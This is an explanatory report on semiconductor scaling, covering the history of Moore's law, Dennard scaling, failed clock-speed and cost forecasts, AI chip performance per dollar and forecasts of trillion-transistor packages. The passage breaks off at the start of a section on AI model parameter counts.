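The transistor counts of the largest processors doubled every two years from 1971 to 1989, before the industry had a shared plan. Moore told Mollick in 2005 that after the 1975 revision "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." The early trend therefore cannot be explained by the common view that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, with companies planning to meet the forecast because they expected their competitors to meet it.

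Competition was much of the reason the trend held in that period, as Mollick's account of the 64-kilobit DRAM shows. American manufacturers tried to get ahead by using techniques meant for the next generation of chips, and nearly all of them ran into delays. In earlier years this would have made the whole generation late, because few other companies could make the chips in quantity. But from 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government had run a research programme with five electronics companies, paying 40 percent of the cost. These companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years before most American manufacturers. By 1983 Japanese companies had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

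DRAMs from different makers were close substitutes, and the cost of each chip fell quickly as production grew. A company that came late had to sell at prices set by rivals who had already cut their costs, and one that attempted too large an advance risked being late. This pushed manufacturers towards the same interval between generations. Intel faced a similar problem when its 10-nanometre process slipped, since Apple and NVIDIA were already buying from TSMC.

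Formal coordination came in the 1990s. The American semiconductor industry published its first national roadmap in 1992, and an international version followed at the end of the decade. The roadmaps set out, year by year, the line widths and other properties that future chips would need. No chip maker builds everything itself. A new process needs lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, masks and design software from separate companies, which must invest years in advance. The roadmaps gave these companies a common date, so a lens maker could expect the coating to be ready when the lens was.

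The record suggests that the industry's roadmaps helped the trend last but were not the main cause. Processor transistor counts grew fastest in the roadmap years, which fits the idea that a published target sped up growth, but larger caches and dies also contributed. The industry issued its last international roadmap of the traditional kind in 2016. The transistor count of NVIDIA's largest die doubled every 2.7 years in the six years before that and every 2.5 years in the six years after. If the trend had lasted mainly because companies followed a shared roadmap, growth should have slowed when the roadmaps ended. However, one company's chips are a weak test, and by then only a few manufacturers were left to coordinate.

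The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell because plants became so expensive. In its usual form, Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. Costs have risen more slowly than that. A leading plant cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s, and at the predicted rate one would have cost more than $100 billion by 2022. TSMC put the cost of its first 3-nanometre plant at about $20 billion, so the actual doubling time was around six years. Even so, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to offer the most advanced processes. Growing sales paid for the plants, and a manufacturer with fewer customers could not have afforded them.

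In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated how much research went into improving chips. They divided the research spending of chip makers and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Assuming a constant rate of doubling, each researcher's contribution fell by nearly 7 percent a year, or by half every decade.

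Bloom and colleagues treated density growth as steady, although by some measures it was already slowing in 2014, so they may have understated the decline in research productivity. They may also have overstated it, because the same research made chips faster and more efficient, and density doesn't measure those gains. Either way, the trend held because the industry kept increasing its spending, not because progress was becoming routine. Anyone who extends the trend into the future is also assuming that spending will keep growing.

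Manufacturers also learned to tolerate defects, which limited the size of a chip in Moore's 1965 argument. HWCooling counts 124 computing blocks on each Rubin die in NVIDIA's diagram, while the product uses an average of 112. NVIDIA can switch off a faulty block and still sell the die. Chu and colleagues report the same practice for Vera, which has 91 processor cores on the die and 88 in use. Spare blocks make it practical to manufacture dies up to the reticle limit, even though nearly every die that large is likely to have a flaw.

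### Predictions that the law would end

Around 1980, many engineers expected optical lithography to stop being useful by the mid-1980s. The method prints a circuit by projecting light through a mask, and light cannot easily print details much smaller than its wavelength. Some companies spent heavily on alternatives. Four decades later, manufacturers still print every advanced chip with some form of light. They print many of the layers with 193-nanometre ultraviolet light from a type of laser first used in lithography in the 1980s.

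The inventions that proved this prediction wrong already existed when people were making it. At IBM, Kanti Jain worked out how to use excimer lasers, which give intense light at short wavelengths. Also at IBM, Hiroshi Ito, Grant Willson and Jean Fréchet developed a coating in which a little light sets off a chain of chemical reactions, making it five to ten times as sensitive as earlier coatings. IBM was using it to make DRAMs by the mid-1980s. The sceptics were right that the existing equipment had a limit, but they wrongly assumed the equipment would not change. Moore made the same mistake when he doubted that optics could get below one micrometre and later below 0.18.

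More recent predictions have done better. In 2013 Robert Colwell, a former chief architect at Intel then working at the US defence research agency DARPA, said that 2020 was the earliest people could call Moore's law dead, and that it might be 2022. Two years later Moore gave it roughly another decade. Colwell's date looks good for density, which grew much more slowly in Apple's chips after 2020, but it was too early for transistors per package, because putting several dies in one package kept the count close to two-year doubling.

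In September 2022, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, while Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, insisted that it was alive. Huang's complaint was partly about cost, but transistor counts in NVIDIA's products have since shown the same split. The count per package has doubled every 1.9 years, which fits Gelsinger's claim, and the count per die every 3.7 years, which fits Huang's. By the end of 2023, Gelsinger was putting the actual doubling time at closer to three years, which matches the record for the largest processor dies since 2006.

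## Which forecasts failed although transistor counts kept rising?

The forecasts that failed were about how much the extra transistors would increase clock speed and reduce the energy per calculation and the cost per transistor. In December 2000 Intel expected its processors of 2005 to have 400 million transistors and run at 10 gigahertz, or ten billion clock cycles a second. Transistor counts reached that level almost on time, but the fastest processor Intel sold in 2005 ran at 3.8 gigahertz. Energy efficiency also improved more slowly after 2000, and the cost of a transistor has fallen much more slowly since about 2011. AI chips have still delivered more computing per dollar each year, mainly because their designers use transistors differently.

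### Why smaller transistors used to run faster on the same power

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

power ≈ C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge needed to switch it, per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. If engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by k, the capacitance also falls by a factor of k, and the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power becomes

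(C/k) × (V/k)² × (k × f) = (C × V² × f) / k²

The same area now holds k² times as many transistors, so power per area stays constant, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. With k = 1.4, a typical step between manufacturing processes, a chip gets twice as many transistors running 40 percent faster and produces no more heat.

The industry followed these rules only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that chip makers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through four generations, until the mid-1990s. They could do this because they had just switched to a type of circuit that used about a tenth of the power. Voltage then fell roughly in line with dimensions until the 130-nanometre process of about 2001. Power per area still rose about thirtyfold, largely because designers doubled clock speeds with each generation instead of raising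 them by 40 percent.

Leakage stopped voltages from falling further. A transistor turns off when the voltage controlling it drops below a threshold, but a little current still flows. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies this current by ten. That figure depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size, so shrinking doesn't help. Designers could have lowered only the supply voltage, but a transistor slows down as its supply voltage approaches the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out that the best compromise has leakage power at about 30 percent of switching power. Once chips had reached that level, lowering the threshold further would have wasted more power than it saved.

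If voltage and clock speed stay fixed, each transistor's switching power falls only by a factor of k, while k² times as many transistors fit in the same area. Power per area therefore rises by 40 percent per generation, or doubles if the clock speed also rises by 40 percent. Rambus, a chip-technology company, dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to between 2005 and 2007. Dennard's own 2006 paper with Cai and Kumar, *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, projects further shrinking at a constant supply voltage.

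Transistor counts have kept rising for two decades since Dennard scaling ended, because designers held clock speeds down and left more of each chip idle at any moment. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without this scaling, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. That would be true if every transistor kept switching faster and faster.

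### The 10-gigahertz forecasts

Intel told AnandTech that the processors of 2005 would have 400 million or more transistors, run at 10 GHz and use less than 1 volt (Shimpi, 2000, *The future of Intel's manufacturing processes*). The Pentium 4, then new, had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz on 1.7 volts. The transistor forecast was close, since Intel released a dual-core Pentium D with 376 million transistors in January 2006. But the clock speed forecast was 2.6 times too high, and the voltage stayed well above 1 volt.

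Intel kept to its plan for several years. *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (Grevstad, 2001) reports that in August 2001 Intel's executive vice president, Paul Otellini, said the Pentium 4 design should reach 10 GHz during its lifetime. In early 2003, according to TechSpot, Intel unveiled a successor, Tejas, meant to launch at 7 GHz or more. Intel delayed Tejas and then, according to TweakTown, shelved it on 7 May 2004. Twenty years later, Intel's Core i9-14900KS could reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts.

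The industry's shared roadmap, *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), went further, forecasting clock speeds of 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016.

| Forecast | Year forecast | Clock speed | Fastest Intel desktop chip released by then | Factor too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2000 | 2005 | 10 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 2.6 |
| ITRS, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.9 GHz | 3.0 |
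| ITRS, 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4.4 GHz | 6.5 |

IBM's mainframe processors were faster, at 5.5 GHz in 2012, but measured against them the forecast for 2016 was still five times too high.

These forecasts extended a trend that had two causes, one of which was bound to run out. *System Drivers* (ITRS, 2011), part of a later edition of the roadmap, explains that clock speeds had doubled with each generation because transistors became 1.4 times as fast and designers also cut the work done in each clock cycle by a factor of 1.4, by dividing each instruction into more and shorter steps. At the 180-nanometre generation, a cycle lasted about as long as 32 simple logic operations in a row. A usable clock signal needs at least six to eight, and every extra step adds overhead. Later editions of the roadmap settled on 12 operations per cycle, so shorter steps could raise the clock speed only about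 2.7 times more.

The roadmap's engineers knew about much of this in 2001. In the talk *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, told students that clock speeds would no longer double with each generation. The group expected them to double about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. Even this slower forecast relied on Dennard scaling, the assumption that failed. Alongside the forecast, Kahng's slides show the threshold voltage of fast transistors dropping from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2013, and leakage rising a thousandfold by 2016.

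In the roadmap's defence, its tables set requirements for suppliers to meet, and some of those requirements had no known solution. Kahng lists the conflict between "requirement" and "prediction" as one of the tensions in producing it. Other people treated the numbers as measurements. The chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, on the website of Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, takes its points for 1976 to 1999 from an economic study of real computers and its points for 2001 to 2016 from the roadmap's 2002 update. More than a third of the apparent 40-year trend was therefore a forecast.

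An industry roadmap included in slides by an Intel engineer, Rusu (2001), gave a much better forecast of 2.7 GHz for 2008. This was about 20 percent too low, as Intel's new desktop processors ran at up to 3.33 GHz in 2008. The roadmap figure was for the clock across the whole chip, whereas the 28.8 GHz figure was for signals that travel only a short distance. By 2013 the roadmap's forecast for growth in clock speed was down to 4 percent a year. The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop chips grew by 2.5 percent a year between 2004 and 2024.

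### Energy per calculation

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, reported in 2010 that the number of computations per joule of energy had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. This trend explained over 98 percent of the variation in the data. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. The slowdown had begun about a decade before Koomey published the trend, but fitting a single trend to fifty years of data had hidden it.

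Extending the old rate from 2000 to 2016 gives an improvement of about 1,170 times, while the slower rate gives about 70 times. The old trend was therefore about 16 times too high by 2016, and the improvement reached that year came six years later than the trend predicted.

Dennard's arithmetic helps explain both rates. Under his rules, the energy of one switch, C × V², falls by a factor of k³, or about 2.8, per generation. If a generation takes two years, efficiency doubles every 1.3 years. With a fixed voltage, energy falls only by a factor of k, and efficiency doubles every four years. The measured 2.6 years lies between the two, which suggests that better circuit design partly made up for the smaller voltage reductions. AMD's laptop processors improved faster, by a factor of 31.7 between 2014 and 2020, or a doubling every 1.2 years, but AMD's measure reflected typical use and so included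 power saved while the computer was idle.

### Dark silicon

After clock speeds stalled, chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. Many people expected performance to keep doubling with each generation as the number of cores doubled. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues argued that power would prevent this, because part of the chip, the "dark silicon", would have to stay switched off to keep the rest within its power limit.

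Rambus quotes an estimate that the energy efficiency of a given chip area improves by only 40 percent per generation. If the number of transistors doubles, only 1.4/2, or 70 percent, of them can be active at the same power and clock speed.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues built a more detailed model. They combined the roadmap's projections for transistors with measurements of more than 150 processors to estimate how fast the best possible chip would run a set of parallel programs. They held the chip's area constant and its power at 125 watts for five generations after the 45-nanometre process. They projected that 21 percent of the chip would have to be powered off at 22 nanometres, and more than half at 8 nanometres. The average speed-up by 2024 would be 7.9 times, compared with 32 times if speed doubled every generation.

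For ordinary desktop processors, the speed-up forecast looks about right. A four-core Intel chip of 2008 ran at 3.2 GHz and used up to 130 watts. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X of 2024 has 16 cores, runs at a base speed of 4.3 GHz and is rated at 170 watts. The extra cores and higher clock speed together give a factor of 5.4. If each core also does about twice as much work per cycle, which is a rough guess, the total is about 11 times, for 30 percent more power. That is somewhat better than the forecast 7.9 but far short of 32.

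The forecast of dark area is harder to score because designers fill the area that would otherwise be dark with cache, which uses little power, or with circuits for particular tasks such as decoding video. They also run many cores below their top speed. The forecast's assumption of fixed power also did not hold for data-centre chips. NVIDIA's GF100 of 2010 used up to 250 watts on 526 square millimetres, and the H100 uses up to 700 watts on 814. Power per area rose 1.8 times while transistor density rose 16 times. Better cooling therefore allowed some of the extra performance, but most of it still had to come from lower power per transistor.

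### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28 nanometres?

The 2001 roadmap set a target of cutting the cost per transistor by 29 percent a year, which halves it every two years. It described this as the historical rate. A new process normally made each wafer more expensive but fitted so many more transistors on it that the cost per transistor fell.

Around 2014 several people in the industry argued that the cost per transistor had stopped falling with the 28-nanometre process, which entered production in 2011. Handel Jones of the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a million logic gates cost 1.4 cents at 28 nanometres, about the same at 20, and 1.6 cents at 16 or 14. The newer processes needed more manufacturing steps because the lithography machines of the time had to print the finest layers in several passes. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google presented figures showing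 that the cost per transistor had been flat since 28 nanometres.

Intel's engineers disagreed, showing charts in which the cost per transistor kept falling at 14 and 10 nanometres because density rose faster than the cost of each wafer. Intel had a commercial reason to say so, and its 10-nanometre process then ran years late. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University gave more independent support for Intel's claim in 2020, when they modelled the price of a hypothetical chip with the same number of transistors in each process.

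| Process | Year | Price per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $1,650 | $2,433 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $2,891 | $453 |
| 16/12 nm | 2015 | $3,984 | $331 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | $238 |

By these estimates, the price of the chip fell by 21 percent a year before 28 nanometres and by 9 percent a year from then until 7 nanometres, and then stopped falling. Jones and Shah would put the end of the decline earlier. They probably disagree partly because a new process produces more defective chips in its first years and gets cheaper as it matures. In either case, the roadmap's forecast of a 29 percent annual decline did not hold past 28 nanometres.

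The newest process may even raise the cost per transistor. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press reports in 2025 put a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000 and a 3-nanometre one at about $20,000. With TSMC's stated density gain of 15 percent, each transistor would cost about 1.3 times as much as on the 3-nanometre process (1.5/1.15).

### Why AI chips still give more for each dollar

Buyers care about how much computing a chip does, not how many transistors it has. A chip can do more computing with each transistor if the work suits it, for example if the work can be done in parallel. In the 2011 roadmap's example, two cores running at half the speed and half the voltage replace one core and do the same work using a quarter of the power. Few chips can halve their voltage today, and many programs don't split easily in two. But training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large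 tables of numbers, and a chip can do thousands of the individual multiplications at once.

Neural networks also tolerate imprecise numbers. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers needs roughly a quarter of the area of one for 16-bit numbers, so designers can fit more 8-bit circuits on a die. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI chips, measured with 16-bit numbers throughout, has grown by 36 percent a year. Shorter number formats and circuits built for multiplying tables of numbers increased speed further.

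In the newest measurement, performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year. Epoch AI calculated this rate from the estimated sales and prices of 24 AI chips between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate, the computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI still gave the 49 percent figure in November 2026. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. Developers who can use the shorter formats may have gained more than 49 percent a year.

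Cheaper transistors account for little of the gain in performance per dollar between two NVIDIA products, the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did and has about 200 times the performance, or 37 times the performance per dollar. It has 208 billion transistors to the P100's 15.3 billion, or 13.6 times as many, so the price per transistor fell by about 10 percent a year. That is close to the rate that Khan and Mann estimated for the years after the 28-nanometre node. Over the nine years, the fall in price raised performance per dollar by a factor of 2.5, and more computing per transistor contributed the other factor of 15.

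Maximum power rose from 300 to 1,400 watts, while performance per watt improved about 43 times, doubling every 1.7 years. That is close to Koomey's old rate, but it applies only to the kind of calculation these chips specialise in.

The 49 percent figure is an uncertain basis for forecasts. Epoch AI gives a range of 36 to 66 percent, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips, so most of the trend comes from a single change of product. The figures also use each chip's theoretical peak speed, which real programs don't reach, and count Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the companies pay to have them made. Most spending goes to NVIDIA, whose prices include a high profit margin, so performance per dollar could rise or fall with competition even if the chips stayed the same.

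## What does the trillion-transistor forecast assume, and where does it stand?

Intel and TSMC have both forecast that a single package will hold a trillion transistors by about 2030. NVIDIA's Rubin has 336 billion, slightly ahead of the pace needed. But the count per die is growing too slowly for two dies to reach a trillion by then, so someone will have to sell a package with at least four, and NVIDIA has reportedly just abandoned one of that size. The forecast also leaves out memory chips and wafer-sized processors, some of which have had more than a trillion transistors for years.

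### The forecasts

At a conference in August 2022, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, set a target of a trillion transistors on a package by 2030, up from 100 billion. Intel called this an "aspiration". Gelsinger (2022) plotted it at the end of a rising line, with a note that future counts are "inherently uncertain" and that the projections relied on products still in design. When Intel (2022) repeated the forecast that December, its press release gave 2030 in the title but "in the next decade" in the text, which could mean as late as 2032. A year later, Intel (2023) gave 2030 again.

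In December 2023, TSMC, which manufactures Rubin, expected packages with more than a trillion transistors and single dies with 200 billion around 2030 (Shilov, *TSMC charts a course to trillion-transistor chips*). Three months later, its chairman and chief scientist predicted more cautiously that a GPU made of several dies would pass a trillion within a decade, or by 2034 (Liu and Wong, 2024, *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*). Zuhair covered their article in *Semiconductor Industry To Achieve One Trillion Transistor Chip Goal*, but the headline gave an earlier date, the end of this decade.

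In 2026, TSMC gave 2030 as its date for trillion-transistor devices, according to The Component Club's *TSMC Working Towards One Trillion Transistor Devices* (2026). The article is a weak source because it misdates one of TSMC's manufacturing processes by four years, but the 2030 date matches the company's earlier forecast.

The last column of this table gives the doubling time that each forecast needs, starting from a leading chip of the time.

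| Forecast | Count | Due | Starting point | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2022 | 1 trillion per package | 2030 | 100 billion | 2.4 years |
| TSMC, 2023 | 1 trillion per package | about 2030 | AMD MI300X, 153 billion | 2.6 years |
| TSMC, 2023 | 200 billion per die | about 2030 | Apple M3 Max, 92 billion | 6.2 years |
| Liu and Wong, 2024 | 1 trillion per GPU | 2034 | NVIDIA Blackwell, 208 billion | 4.4 years |
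| TSMC, 2026 | 1 trillion per package | 2030 | NVIDIA Rubin, 336 billion | 2.5 years |

None of these forecasts requires growth as fast as Moore's law. Intel's tenfold rise in eight years is 3.32 doublings, or one every 2.4 years. Doubling every two years would have turned 100 billion transistors into 1.6 trillion by 2030.

### The schedule so far

Intel's forecast is for tenfold growth in eight years. At a steady rate, transistor counts would grow 3.16 times (the square root of ten) in the first four years, reaching 316 billion at the end of 2026. Rubin has 6 percent more than that.

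Getting from Rubin to a trillion takes another 1.57 doublings. The arrival date depends on which past rate continues:

| Doubling time | Basis | Years from December 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 years | Moore's law | 3.1 | early 2030 |
| 2.4 years | Intel's forecast | 3.8 | autumn 2030 |
| 2.9 years | Blackwell to Rubin | 4.6 | mid-2031 |
| 3.7 years | Count per large die since the H100 | 5.8 | autumn 2032 |

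These dates assume smooth growth, but the transistor count per package jumps when a company adds dies. It is more useful to estimate how many dies a trillion transistors would take and when any company will be able to join that many in one package.

### How many dies a trillion takes

Rubin's two computing dies hold at most 168 billion transistors each and are already at the reticle limit, so a die can hold more only if they are packed more densely. TSMC's 2-nanometre process adds about 15 percent to density. A14, due in 2028, adds about 23 percent more, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026). TSMC (2026) plans to follow it in 2029 with A13, which saves 6 percent of the area. The saving comes from shrinking A14's layout to 97 percent of its length and width (Nenni, *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview*, 2026).

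If a future die gets the full benefit of each process, the counts work out as follows:

| Process | Transistors per large die | Dies needed for a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm (Rubin) | 168 billion | 6 |
| 2 nm | 193 billion | 6 |
| A14 | 238 billion | 5 |
| A13 | 253 billion | 4 |

Two dies would hold only about 500 billion transistors even on the 2029 process. TSMC's separate forecast of 200 billion on one die looks more likely to hold, since A14 should exceed it if a customer designs another die at the reticle limit.

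New lithography machines could tighten the reticle limit. The newest "high-NA" machines print finer lines but expose only half the area at once, so chip makers would need about twice as many dies or a way to join two exposures. TSMC has no plans to use them for the processes in the table. The machines cost $400 million each, roughly double the price of current ones, according to a Reuters article reposted by user nl (2026) in *TSMC 2026 Technology Symposium Santa Clara 22 April 2026*.

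### Joining and stacking dies

TSMC's main method for joining dies is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The dies sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with fine wiring that connects them to one another and to stacks of memory. The interposer sits on a substrate, which connects the package to the rest of the computer. Interposers can be larger than the reticle limit, and TSMC gives their size as a multiple of it.

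TSMC now produces packages of 5.5 reticles, or about 4,700 square millimetres. It plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large computing dies and 20 memory stacks, and an even larger one for 2029. Ten of Rubin's dies would have nearly 1.7 trillion transistors, so the 2028 package could pass a trillion without any improvement in density. But TSMC still has to deliver the planned package, and a customer has to order a product that fills it.

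According to Nenni, TSMC expects a CoWoS package in 2029 to have up to 48 times as many computing transistors as one in 2024, which would mean doubling every 0.9 years. It is unclear which package TSMC used as the starting point. If it was Blackwell, the 2029 package would have 10 trillion transistors. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expects at least 24 stacked computing dies on a 14-reticle interposer. With 24 dies, each would need 416 billion transistors, far more than A14 can fit. If TSMC started from a single-die package like the H100, the total would be 3.8 trillion, or a plausible 160 billion per die. Even 3.8 trillion is nearly four times the forecast for 2030.

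Stacking computing dies in pairs saves interposer area, since three pairs take up no more room than three single dies. Intel's case for a trillion transistors relied heavily on stacking. In its December 2022 research, Intel bonded dies with connections only 3 micrometres apart, close enough for separate dies to work almost as one. It also presented transistors made from a material three atoms thick, which the arithmetic above does not require. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC plans to stack a 2-nanometre die on a 3-nanometre one in 2026 and two A14 dies in 2029, with connections 4.5 micrometres apart. If stacking comes late, designers can still place the dies side by side but will need a larger interposer.

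### Rubin Ultra and the trouble with large packages

NVIDIA has reportedly cancelled Rubin Ultra, the four-die version of Rubin. It presented Rubin Ultra in March 2026 as a 2027 product with 16 memory stacks. Rubin Ultra would have had about 670 billion transistors, and growth at the pace of Moore's law would have reached a trillion little more than a year later.

On 30 June SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA would instead sell a two-die package under the same name. According to *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* (龙, 2026), another research firm, Global Semi Research, attributed the change to the substrate, which bent in several directions under four dies arranged two by two and no longer made full contact with them. NVIDIA did not comment. Some readers accused SemiAnalysis of bias against NVIDIA, and others complained that the news had been circulating since March, though that gives little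 reason to doubt it.

The explanation is physically reasonable. Silicon, resin and metal expand by different amounts as they warm up, and the mismatch grows with the size of the package. In April Ian Cutress, an analyst at the consultancy More Than Moore, told Reuters that bending and cracking had been problems for Rubin. Size may also have been an obstacle. TSMC's 14-reticle plan allows ten reticles for ten large dies and four for 20 memory stacks. In those proportions, the original Rubin Ultra would have needed about seven reticles, more than the 5.5 that TSMC makes now.

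Later reports concern other parts of the product, so the evidence for the cancellation remains unofficial. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026), for example, covers a delay that SemiAnalysis blamed on problems with a circuit board.

If the reports are right, transistor counts will probably fall behind the forecast by the end of 2027, though they could catch up later. Intel's path requires 422 billion transistors per package at the end of 2027 and 562 billion a year later. A two-die Rubin Ultra with the same transistor count as Rubin would be 20 percent short of the first figure. Another company could meet the target, but AMD's MI455X has only 320 billion transistors.

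Chip makers may also switch from round wafers to square panels for building interposers. A 14-reticle interposer could measure 100 by 120 millimetres. Only three would fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer, covering about half of it, while six would fit on a square panel measuring 310 millimetres on each side. *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026) estimates that TSMC uses about 45 percent of each wafer's area and could use more than 80 percent of a panel's.

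According to TechNews' *輝達 Feynman 晶片有望搶頭香* (2026), the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects TSMC to begin volume production on panels in the second half of 2028, for packages larger than 9.5 reticles. NVIDIA's Feynman, the generation after Rubin, may be the first to use panels. TSMC has played down the need for them. *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (Shilov, 2026) reports TSMC's view that the wafer-based method can handle the largest AI processors and grow to 58 large dies in a package. A delay to panels would raise costs, but it would not by itself rule out a trillion transistors by 2030.

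### Yield, capacity, power and memory

Random manufacturing faults look like a minor risk. Silicon Semiconductor reports that more than 98 percent of TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages work. If faults occur at the same rate per unit of area, 0.98^(14/5.5), or about 95 percent, of 14-reticle packages should work. Each failure would waste more, because it could mean throwing away ten good computing dies and 20 memory stacks. This calculation understates the risk from bending, which can affect every package of a given design.

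Packaging capacity is also short. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports industry talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. 黃 expects 120,000 a month by the end of 2026 and considers even that too little for NVIDIA alone. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC expects its capacity for joining and stacking dies to grow by more than 80 percent a year through 2027. A company could still make the first trillion-transistor package during a shortage, but the shortage could lead it to prefer using its share of wafers for a larger number of small packages, particularly if customers can link those in a rack.

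Power would be harder to manage. NVIDIA's GB300 uses up to 1,400 watts for 208 billion transistors, and at the same power per transistor a trillion would use 6,700 watts. The Component Club reports that TSMC expects each new process to cut power by about 30 percent. A14 is three steps beyond Blackwell's process, so at that rate the total would fall to about 2,300 watts (6,700 × 0.7³). That is still more than 2,000 amperes at roughly one volt, and the power lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. TSMC plans a version of A14 for 2029 that delivers power through the back of the die, where the wires don't compete for space with those carrying signals.

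Stacked dies spread their heat over a smaller area than dies placed side by side, and heat from one has to escape through the other. As with dark silicon, this limits how many transistors can switch at once and how fast, but not how many the package can contain. A trillion-transistor product could arrive on time but run well below its top speed, and customers would be paying for silicon they could not fully use.

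They would also need enough memory to keep it supplied with data. Rubin has four memory stacks for each large die, while TSMC's 14-reticle package has room for two per die. Nenni reports that TSMC expects memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory, to grow 34-fold from 2024 to 2029. If the number of computing transistors grows 48-fold, each will have about 30 percent less bandwidth. Memory is already scarce, and a company that can't buy enough for two dies has little reason to add more dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes test versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, compared with Rubin's 288.

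### What counts as a chip?

The American company Cerebras already sells a processor with four trillion transistors, the WSE-3, which takes up most of a 12-inch wafer. The lithography machine prints the wafer one field at a time, as usual, but Cerebras connects the fields with wiring across the gaps instead of cutting them apart. Because the processor is one continuous piece of silicon, it also counts as a single die, and it has 20 times as many transistors as TSMC forecast for a single die in 2030.

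TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* gives the WSE-3 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. At six transistors per bit, that memory uses about 2.1 trillion transistors, more than half of the chip's total. The WSE-3's predecessor, the WSE-2, had 2.6 trillion and was on sale before Gelsinger made the forecast. PC Gamer's *Intel says there will be one trillion transistors on chips by 2030* nevertheless named Apple's M1 Ultra, with 114 billion, as the largest commercial processor of 2022. One reason to treat wafer-sized chips separately is that they remain specialised. R&D World notes that they need their own software and are hard to scale beyond one wafer, and that racks of GPUs still dominate AI training.

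Flash memory had passed a trillion by 2022 too. Micron sold a package that year with 16 stacked dies and 5.3 trillion transistors.

Intel's starting figure makes sense only if it excludes stacked memory. Its example of a package with more than 100 billion transistors was Ponte Vecchio, a GPU for data centres. The largest version had 128 gigabytes of stacked memory, which at one transistor per bit is about a trillion transistors. Taken literally, Intel's target of a trillion transistors "on a package" had already been roughly met by its own product in 2022. Rubin has 2.8 trillion with its memory included.

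The forecast is still undecided only for processors built from several separately cut dies, not counting their memory stacks. Liu and Wong came closest to specifying this by predicting a "multichiplet GPU". Even that definition may soon become less clear, because TSMC plans to offer a 40-reticle system in 2029 that mounts finished computing dies and memory on a wafer-sized base. If such a system is the first to pass a trillion transistors by this count, whether Intel and TSMC were right will depend on whether people accept it as a package.

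## How fast did parameter counts grow up to 2023, and what was forecast from that growth?

OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in June 2018, and by January 2021 a Google model had 1.6 trillion. That year NVIDIA's chief executive forecast models of more than 100 trillion parameters by 2023, and the head of Cerebras, another chip company, expected OpenAI's GPT-4 to be about that large. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion, so both forecasts were about 56 times too high. The fastest growth had ended in 2020, but the slowdown was easy to miss because mixture-of-experts models kept setting new records.

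### Seventy years of model sizes

In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compiled the parameter counts of 238 models. The earliest dates from 1952, but 80 percent of the collection dates from after 2010. A model qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, beat the best previous result on a relevant test, or was used in an important product such as a search engine. They included only the largest model from each paper. The collection therefore covers notable models rather than typical ones.

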